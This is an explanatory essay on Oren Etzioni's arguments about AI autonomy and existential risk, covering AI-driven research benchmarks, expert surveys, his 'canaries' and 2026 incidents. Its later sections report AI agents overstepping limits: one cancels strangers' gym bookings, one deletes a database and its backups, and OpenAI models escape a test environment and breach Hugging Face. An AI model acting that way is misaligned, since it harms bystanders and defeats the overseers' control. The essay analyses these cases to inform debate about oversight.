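How much human work this leaves depends on the problem. Google DeepMind could set up most of its experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The user has to supply a problem description, a starting program and usually the scoring method. Writing a good scoring method can be most of the work when people don't yet know exactly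 what they want.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI companies now use language models throughout their research. Anthropic's September estimate was that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). This is the company's own figure, so it is less reliable than an outside measurement would be.

The share of work that AI does also doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered an August report in which Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Claude was already writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main software.

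TasteVal is better evidence of skill because it compared models with people under the same conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. If the best human attempt needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

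The multiplier for leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results had doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models were improving much faster in how quickly they reached the experts' level than in how far they surpassed it.

The models also had weaknesses as researchers. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found none in which a major part was new to the literature. The same was true of the human submissions, so this doesn't show that the models were less original than the experts. It may only show that people can do well on such problems by combining known methods.

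When Claude helps to build the next Claude, it writes code and runs experiments, and a training process then produces a new set of weights. Claude does not rewrite its own weights at will. The Decoder, covering a report that Anthropic published in June 2026, described full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, as a scenario for the future. But the fact that models don't edit themselves is less reassuring than Etzioni's wording suggests, because capabilities can still grow from one model to the next, and people may contribute less to each new version.

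People still decide which problems are worth working on, and TasteVal did not test that ability. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reported Anthropic's caution that Claude had not yet shown the judgement to choose the most important problems. Claude was improving at smaller decisions. Anthropic gave models records of research sessions that stopped just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Its Mythos Preview model picked a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for an earlier model in November 2025.

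People also usually decide what counts as success. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems that did not tell the models how the results would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. In almost every one of these runs, Opus 5.0 built its own test, often using public data as a stand-in for the hidden test.

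## Autonomy, danger and the date of human-level AI

A model that builds its own test when nobody supplies one is acting with considerable autonomy, even though people chose the problem. Judging Etzioni's claim that intelligence does not bring autonomy requires distinguishing the ordinary sense of the word, acting without step-by-step direction, from the stronger sense of choosing one's own final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake.

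Etzioni first made the claim in a December 2014 essay answering Musk and Hawking. In the essay, as extracted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the popular dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that expecting AI to start doing what it wants for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations.

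The calculator comparison works for the stronger sense of autonomy, because a faster calculator has no more preference about which sums to do than a slow one. It works less well for the ordinary sense, because a calculator stops after each answer and waits for someone to press a key, and engineers can remove the waiting. A commenter made this point under SeekingEternity's *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, writing that a program that solves problems on request is one programming loop away from being an agent. Another commenter replied that nobody had shown rigorously that general intelligence and autonomy are inseparable, so Etzioni was right not to equate them.

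Developers have since written the loop, which Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, call the harness, the ordinary code that decides when to run a model and gives it access to tools such as a browser. They describe how the programmer Simon Willison gave Anthropic's Fable model the goal of tracking down a stray scroll bar in a web application. The model found the fault, and it chose nearly all the intermediate steps itself. While Willison was away, it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot program, built a page that reproduced the fault and set up a local web server to collect measurements.

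Fable could work this way because people had written a harness for it, so Etzioni was right that intelligence does not produce autonomy by itself. But people write harnesses because models have become good enough to be useful without supervision. Etzioni did something similar when he co-founded Vercept, whose agent looks at a user's screen, finds the buttons and carries out the task. He told GeekWire in early 2026 that he had grown so tired of following ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions that he asked it which of them worked for the other. Anthropic bought Vercept in February 2026.

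### A danger that needs no will of its own

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published the main reply to Etzioni, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2016. They wrote that the risk comes from deploying an optimiser that is more intelligent than the people who wrote its objective, and does not depend on a machine becoming conscious or malevolent. An optimiser is a process that searches for whatever scores best on some objective, and the actions of a more intelligent one may be hard to predict and impossible to undo. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described the problem in 1960, and Dafoe and Russell said that nobody had solved it.

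A case from the summer of 2026 shows how this works on a small scale. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan describe an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Let A be the set of plans an agent can find and U(a) the score that plan a earns. The agent chooses

a* = argmax U(a), over all a in A

Suppose the score is simply the chance that the user gets a place, while what the user really wants, V, also counts harm to other people. The numbers here are invented:

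| Plan | U: chance of a place | Harm to others | V = U − harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the waiting list | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ask the gym for an extra place | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cancel someone else's booking | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

An agent too weak to work out how to cancel bookings will ask the gym, and V is 0.4. A more capable agent finds the third plan and chooses it, and V falls to −1. V falls only because the agent has found more plans; its goal is the same, and it has not developed a will of its own. Finding more plans can never lower the best available U, but it can lower V, so the agent may do more harm as it becomes more intelligent.

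A more intelligent agent also understands better what people mean, which would help if it used this understanding when choosing a plan. But it may be able to describe the harm accurately and still give it no weight. Another commenter on the LessWrong post wrote in 2014 that an autonomous AI doesn't need to create its own final goals, because "the will we give it" is enough to do the damage.

Etzioni had worked on this problem himself. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld published *The First Law of Robotics*, proposing that people give planning programs a list of conditions that the programs must not disturb while pursuing a goal. In the gym example, one such condition would be that other people keep their bookings. Etzioni and Weld warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers could make them safe. In his 2014 essay, Etzioni answered a different fear, that machines would acquire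 purposes of their own.

The word "genie" has been used for two fears about AI. Etzioni's title denied that deep learning was a genie about to escape. Schneier and Raghavan mean the genie of folklore, which must obey and grants the wish exactly as worded. They distinguish an agent that misreads a request, such as one that buys a coffee plantation when asked for coffee, from one that gets the right result in a way that harms everything around it.

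### What the 2016 survey measured

Dafoe and Russell were replying to an article Etzioni had published in MIT Technology Review that September. Etzioni wanted to show that experts did not share the fears of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to spread them. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had asked 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives to distinguished researchers, when we would achieve superintelligence. It did so on Etzioni's behalf, and the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty Fellows replied.

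| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 percent of respondents put superintelligence there. According to the article's subtitle, few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

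Dafoe and Russell objected that the survey asked about dates, not danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", though he was one of the best-known people warning of the risk. Bostrom also thought the experts' typical dates were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the same data would support a headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

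They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Only 29 replied, fewer than in Etzioni's survey, but Etzioni had not asked about danger, so his results could not support his subtitle.

In a reply published on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that both sides wanted to judge the risk from data, which his article had offered, and that both thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't answer the objection about dates and danger, and ended by saying that time would tell.

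In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey, asking 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about both the date and the danger of human-level AI. Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 2047 date falls in the "more than 25 years" band of Etzioni's survey, so researchers can expect human-level AI to take decades and still consider it dangerous.

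Such dates are rough. The date for a 50 percent chance moved to 2116 when Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could take over every occupation instead of every task.

### Ten years into the decades

The closing lines of the *Wired* article left it unclear when Etzioni's "decades" began. He was clearer in an interview with Scientific American that autumn. The interviewer said he had put human-level AI at least 25 years away, which means 2041 at the earliest, and he defended the figure by citing the survey of Fellows. He said the survey had asked about a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense", a lower bar than the one the Fellows had considered. He also called the existential risks that Musk talked about "decades away if not centuries away"; two decades counted from 2016 would end in 2036.

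Neither forecast has failed, because neither date has arrived. The Fellows were right about the first ten years, since in 2026 no system is much smarter than the best people in practically every field. But some of the progress surprised Etzioni. On the GeekWire podcast at the end of 2023, he called the past year a wake-up call and doubted that anyone in the field had anticipated how quickly and dramatically AI would arrive in the form of ChatGPT. His view of existential risk changed less. In June 2023 he told the New York Times that "hypothetical" was too polite a word for talk of it.

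Much of Etzioni's case against worrying depends on the date. He told Scientific American that AI could "absolutely" spell doom for humanity over a thousand years, but he objected to letting this distract people from jobs and weapons. If human-level AI arrives a few decades earlier than he expects, he has much less reason to postpone the subject. Dafoe and Russell warned against confident dates by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Within 24 hours, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

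### Where the four canaries stand

In February 2020, again in MIT Technology Review, Etzioni proposed warning signs that human-level AI is near. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. He named four and said the list was illustrative. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the article with objections after each part.

Of the limits on AI that Etzioni described, the inability to hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic has most clearly been overcome. Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa said it didn't know. Etzioni concluded that Alexa could not tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag, and that a machine with this problem was hardly poised to take over the world.

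But Alexa lagged behind the research of the time. A reader of the LessWrong post noted that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had raised the best language-model score on a set of such puzzles from 63 to 71 percent, while people scored about 92 percent. In late 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at Etzioni's institute reported 90.1 percent on the original puzzles, but warned that quirks in such tests could make machines look more sensible than they were.

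ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a real person picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Current models can hold a substantive conversation, which is all the canary required, though Etzioni might still doubt that they understand, as he did with GPT-3.

Self-driving cars have met part of Etzioni's standard, which was human-level driving, including in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Waymo, Google's sister company, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. In 2025 its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. But Waymo chooses and prepares the areas where its cars work, while a competent human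 can drive in an unfamiliar town. Waymo staff can also advise a car remotely in unclear situations.

Etzioni asked for an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues across a wide range of cases. In 2025 Tao Tu and colleagues at Google published a test in which actors playing patients typed their symptoms to either a language model or one of 20 family doctors. Across 159 cases, specialists rated the model higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and its diagnoses were more accurate.

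People who are not acting may be harder to help. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and let some of them consult a language model. When the models were given the full scenario, they named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than a control group, partly because they left out important details. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, AI has come closer to matching a doctor's knowledge and conversation than to doing a doctor's whole job.

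The remaining canary was the automatic formulation of learning problems. Etzioni's example was a teenager who wants independence from her parents, decides to learn to drive, notices that her parking is weak and practises it. In 2020 he wrote that machines did not even remotely replicate any of this. They now do some of it. The models in the TasteVal tests chose their own experiments and learned from the results, but people gave them the reason to work on the problem, which corresponds to the teenager's wish for independence. The part still missing, supplying that reason themselves, is close to autonomy in the stronger sense.

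### Was there ample time?

Etzioni wrote that once a canary fell there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design robust off switches and decide on red lines. *Response to Oren Etzioni* argues that this conflicts with the purpose of the canaries. If a canary such as AI doctors would mean human-level AI was close, waiting for it would leave little time for preparation that might take many years. The post compares his position to cutting the budget for disease control until a local outbreak has begun.

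Etzioni replied to this kind of argument by comparing planning for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. He wrote that such reasoning can justify almost anything, since one could equally imagine a god who punishes belief. The post's answer is that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was small but far larger than the chance of a house fire, for which people buy insurance. This is the better argument, provided the probability is not tiny, and Etzioni gave no figure for it.

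Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI still does not match people across the whole range of mental tasks, so Etzioni's claim, read literally, could still prove true. But developers have not used those four years to make their controls robust. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that in July 2026 OpenAI models left the company's test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The immediate consequences were limited.

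The case also shows a problem with Etzioni's deadline, which was the arrival of human-level AI. An agent can do serious harm without being able to make an omelette or cross a road, two of his examples of human versatility. People needed working limits by the time agents could act on other people's computers, which happened before AI reached human level.

### Rogue AI or human error

Etzioni responded in an August 2026 GeekWire column that nobody should have felt blindsided, because the agents were doing what AI does. He repeated his 2018 point that AI given a goal will pursue it whether or not people like the implications, and shortened it to "Anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong." He added that this required only an imperfect boundary and a score to maximise, not superintelligence. He, Dafoe and Russell now agree on this point, although he still rejects the idea of an all-powerful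 AI that nobody could stop.

Etzioni's remedy is "bounded autonomy", which means limiting what an agent can access instead of shaping its goals. Software outside the model enforces the limits, as a circuit breaker cuts the current whatever caused the surge. He is sceptical of the main alternative, training models to share human values, partly because a model that behaves properly 99.9 percent of the time would still commit a thousand violations in every million tasks.

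The same arithmetic applies to boundaries, which also fail occasionally. Even when they hold, an agent with access to someone's email or bank account can do a lot of damage. Bounded autonomy works best when the agent doesn't need the access being withheld. Schneier and Raghavan recount that in April 2026, an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. Denying it access to the backups would have limited the loss, whatever the agent was trying to do.

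Others disagreed about how much of the July incident to attribute to the machines. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quoted Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the incident a warning shot against making AI any smarter. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said on a programme featured by the AI Now Institute that talk of autonomy and intent was convenient for OpenAI because it drew attention away from the company's failure to follow basic engineering practice. In an interview with Brangham and Norris of PBS, the researcher Gary Marcus also blamed OpenAI's weak monitoring, although he found the systems' power alarming too.

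These explanations are compatible. People made an error when they set the task and built an inadequate boundary. The agents then took a route that nobody had chosen for them, which is autonomy in the ordinary sense. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos explained the behaviour without attributing to the models any goals of their own. He said that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to.

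Etzioni had told GeekWire early in 2026 that agents were "still tools", rejecting the suggestion by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that they were a new digital species. He called them unreliable "power tools" that might save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. The word "tool" fits systems that do not choose their final goals, but it can also suggest something that does nothing until a person uses it. Willison's scroll-bar hunt shows that this second meaning fits agents poorly.

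In October 2026 Etzioni debated the July incident with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Years earlier, on the Seattle radio station KUOW, both had been optimistic about life with intelligent machines but feared what dictators might do with AI weapons. In the 2026 debate, according to Etzioni (2026) in *Etzioni on AI*, they disagreed about whether the incident was rogue AI or human error. They agreed that AI companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.
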